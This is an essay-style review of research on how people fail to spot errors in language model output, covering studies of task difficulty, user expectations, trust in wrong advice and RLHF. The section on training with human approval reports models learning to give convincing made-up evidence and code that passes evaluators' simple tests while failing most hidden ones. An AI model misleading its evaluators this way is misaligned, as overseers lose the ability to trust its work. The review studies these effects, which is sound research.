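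*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns the use of AI systems for safety research, predicts that these systems will make "alien" mistakes that reviewers struggle to identify. It also predicts that the errors in their work will resemble those that people don't spot. Both can be true because reviewers remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they overlook, which may not be errors that people would make themselves.

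A second model may be no better at catching errors, since models often make the same ones. Asking the same model again can expose an error that changes from run to run, but not one the model repeats every time.

### No safe level of difficulty

People often judge what a model can do by how hard the task would be for a person. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works for 32 models. Ten were OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten were from Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve were from BLOOM, an openly developed family. Some were trained only to predict text, while others had further training, such as instruction tuning.

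The researchers used five kinds of task and put every question to the models in 15 different wordings. They also asked people how likely a person was to fail, and used the replies to place each question on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | "efe" (fee) | 18% |
| Anagrams | "ngiotuq" (quoting) | 50% |
| Anagrams | "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) | 97% |
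| Geography | The largest city less than 27 km from Toronto | 92% |
| Science | What shining a light through a diamond can do | 37% |
| Transforming text | Finding the domain in an email address | 39% |

People rated only some of the questions. For most tasks, the researchers estimated difficulty from a feature that tracked people's expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carried digits in a sum.

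Models were generally less accurate on the questions that people expected to be harder, so people's expectations help predict which of two questions a model is more likely to get wrong. But the models also failed on some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and was nearly perfect only on science questions of up to medium difficulty.

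However, the lowest level wasn't always easy for people. The participants, mostly non-experts, expected high failure rates on some of the tasks. A model that gets the Toronto question wrong is failing at something most people couldn't do either.

Zhou and colleagues sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer might be a refusal or text that doesn't answer the question. For the answers that weren't correct, they calculated

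share wrong = incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant)

Suppose an older model gives 30 correct, 20 incorrect and 50 avoidant answers to 100 questions, and a newer one gives 65, 30 and 5. The newer model is more than twice as accurate, but it also gives more wrong answers. Among the questions each model fails to answer correctly, the share it gets wrong rather than avoids rises from 29% to 86%. The real models changed in the same direction. Their accuracy rose, but avoidance fell sharply with further training and almost disappeared in GPT-4, and plausible wrong answers replaced much of it. Models also rarely became much more avoidant as questions got harder.

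The older models' avoidant answers aren't evidence that they could detect their own limits, because those answers tended to be text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Later models more often produced a statement such as "I don't know". But users can at least tell from a garbled reply that something has gone wrong.

In a second study, people judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They accepted few wrong answers on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. Both tasks are easy to check. For an anagram, anyone can compare the letters of an answer such as "quoting" with the letters given. On the other tasks, people reliably caught errors at almost no level of difficulty. They could recognize hard questions, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them.

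Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded in the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is not the solution. His conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry than these participants did. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a data researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that the work was interesting and careful.

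The study's main limitation is the age of the models. It excluded models that use tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such models may behave differently. They later published dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but they call these examples anecdotal.

No one seems to have fully repeated the study on models from 2025 or 2026, though newer studies bear on parts of it. Models from 2026 still almost never replied that they didn't know the answers to Nguyen and colleagues' riddles. Models also remain sensitive to wording, some more than others. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score based on ten versions of each request. On one type of instruction, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%.

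*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) also claims that bigger models are less reliable, but it measures how far a model's predictions depart from a stronger model's during a reply. Larger models started closer to the stronger model but deteriorated faster as the reply went on. No people checked the replies, and the results only cover models up to 14 billion parameters.

### What one answer leads people to expect

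Users also learn where a model is likely to fail by watching it work. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a model was to get a question right, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

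Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to produce one. They also trained BERT to predict when people would change their minds. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

These generalizations can make a more capable model less dependable in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees A's limits will ask it only arithmetic questions, and its answers will all be correct. The same user may see B do multivariable calculus and conclude that it can do any mathematics. If a third of the user's questions are about single-variable calculus, a third of B's answers will be wrong.

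To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight of them. The score for each question is

score = y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the estimated chance that people give it of being right. A larger α puts more weight on the model's mistakes. Setting α to 1 suits a user who relies on the model when at least 50% sure of it, and setting it to 99 suits one who has to be 99% sure. The researchers divided the average score by the highest possible one. These are four of the models:

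| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes counted little and the worst when they counted heavily. But the scores in the last column are very close and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations also came from BERT's predictions, not from people who had used these models.

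When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how little people trust the model on the questions it gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give both Alpaca and GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions each one missed, so GPT-4's errors were about as hard to foresee as those of Alpaca, a much weaker model. The score adjusts for how many questions each model misses, and GPT-4 missed fewer, so it doesn't show that relying on GPT-4 would lead to more errors in total.

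Some failures would surprise almost anyone. Llama 2 70B correctly worked out where Claire ended up after football players swapped positions, but it failed on a nearly identical question about Alice.

*Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments with mathematics tasks on which ChatGPT's accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and their false beliefs could persist after they had seen many of its results. Predicting this way worked better on Zhou and colleagues' tasks, where human difficulty did predict accuracy.

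In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues let 577 people use an AI system to generate diagrams and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the system less when they saw more errors. Errors on easier diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on harder ones, although failures on easy tasks might be expected to shake people's confidence more.

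### Training on human approval

Training may also make errors harder to recognize. If developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, a wrong answer that looks right earns as much reward as a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by having people evaluate a model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

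One model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model of the same size wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

Training rewards came from automatic substitutes for human judgement. For the reading task, the researchers used either a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple ones.

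| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. They spent as much time on the reading task as before and slightly more on the programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

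After training, the reading model gave more convincing made-up evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors that evaluators usually look for. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. This fits the argument that selection for approval leaves the errors people overlook, but it doesn't show that the errors became more like people's own.

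Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, question whether ordinary training would have this effect. They found that the reading model was given so little of each passage in training that GPT-4o estimated 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The models that assigned the rewards weren't given the passage at all. The reading model therefore had no way to learn the right answer and could improve its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

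Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had seen no improvement. When Chandna's team cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage. According to the critique, Wen defended the missing passages by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either.

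The critique repeats only one of the three set-ups and includes no human evaluators. It does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these models. But the size of the increase is weak evidence of what happens when a model can earn its reward by answering correctly. This objection applies less to the programming result, though about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off during training there too.

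### Familiar errors and strange ones

People evidently do accept tempting wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In a trial run, students got only 47% right. Because each question has only one wrong option, an assistant that argues for it is arguing for the mistake that people make.

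Participants discussed five of the questions with an assistant. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. True claims had an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their answer. The assistants had instructions to argue for a given side, so they may have been more persuasive than a model that simply makes a mistake.

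Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people on an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test and found that faulty AI advice consistently lowered accuracy. In the third experiment, a small bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Feedback helped in both studies, but people who need a model's help often have no correct answer to compare with the model's.

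The closest evidence on strange errors comes from a field experiment in *Human Learning about AI*, in which a chatbot gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those less similar to a sensible human answer reduced trust and continued use more. Strange errors may therefore make people more wary. But the experiment measured trust, and people can lose trust in a chatbot without being able to spot its other mistakes.

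In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly described invented citations and facts. The study attributes this partly to what they were able to notice, since spotting flawed reasoning requires knowledge of the subject. Such reports don't show how many errors people missed. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how everyday users check AI output.

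No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether people detect human-like errors less often than strange ones. A simple test would show some people the common wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents, and others a strange one, 40 cents, both stated with equal confidence. The second is probably easier to reject, because the bat alone would then cost $1.40, more than the $1.10 total.

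That would test only whether people recognize an error once they look at it. An error can also be hard to foresee because of where it occurs, as with GPT-4's errors on ciphers with rare shifts. To measure whether people foresee such errors, the experiment would have to let them choose which answers to check. It would also need to record how each person answers without the model, because the worry about shared errors applies mainly to checkers who would have made the same mistake themselves.
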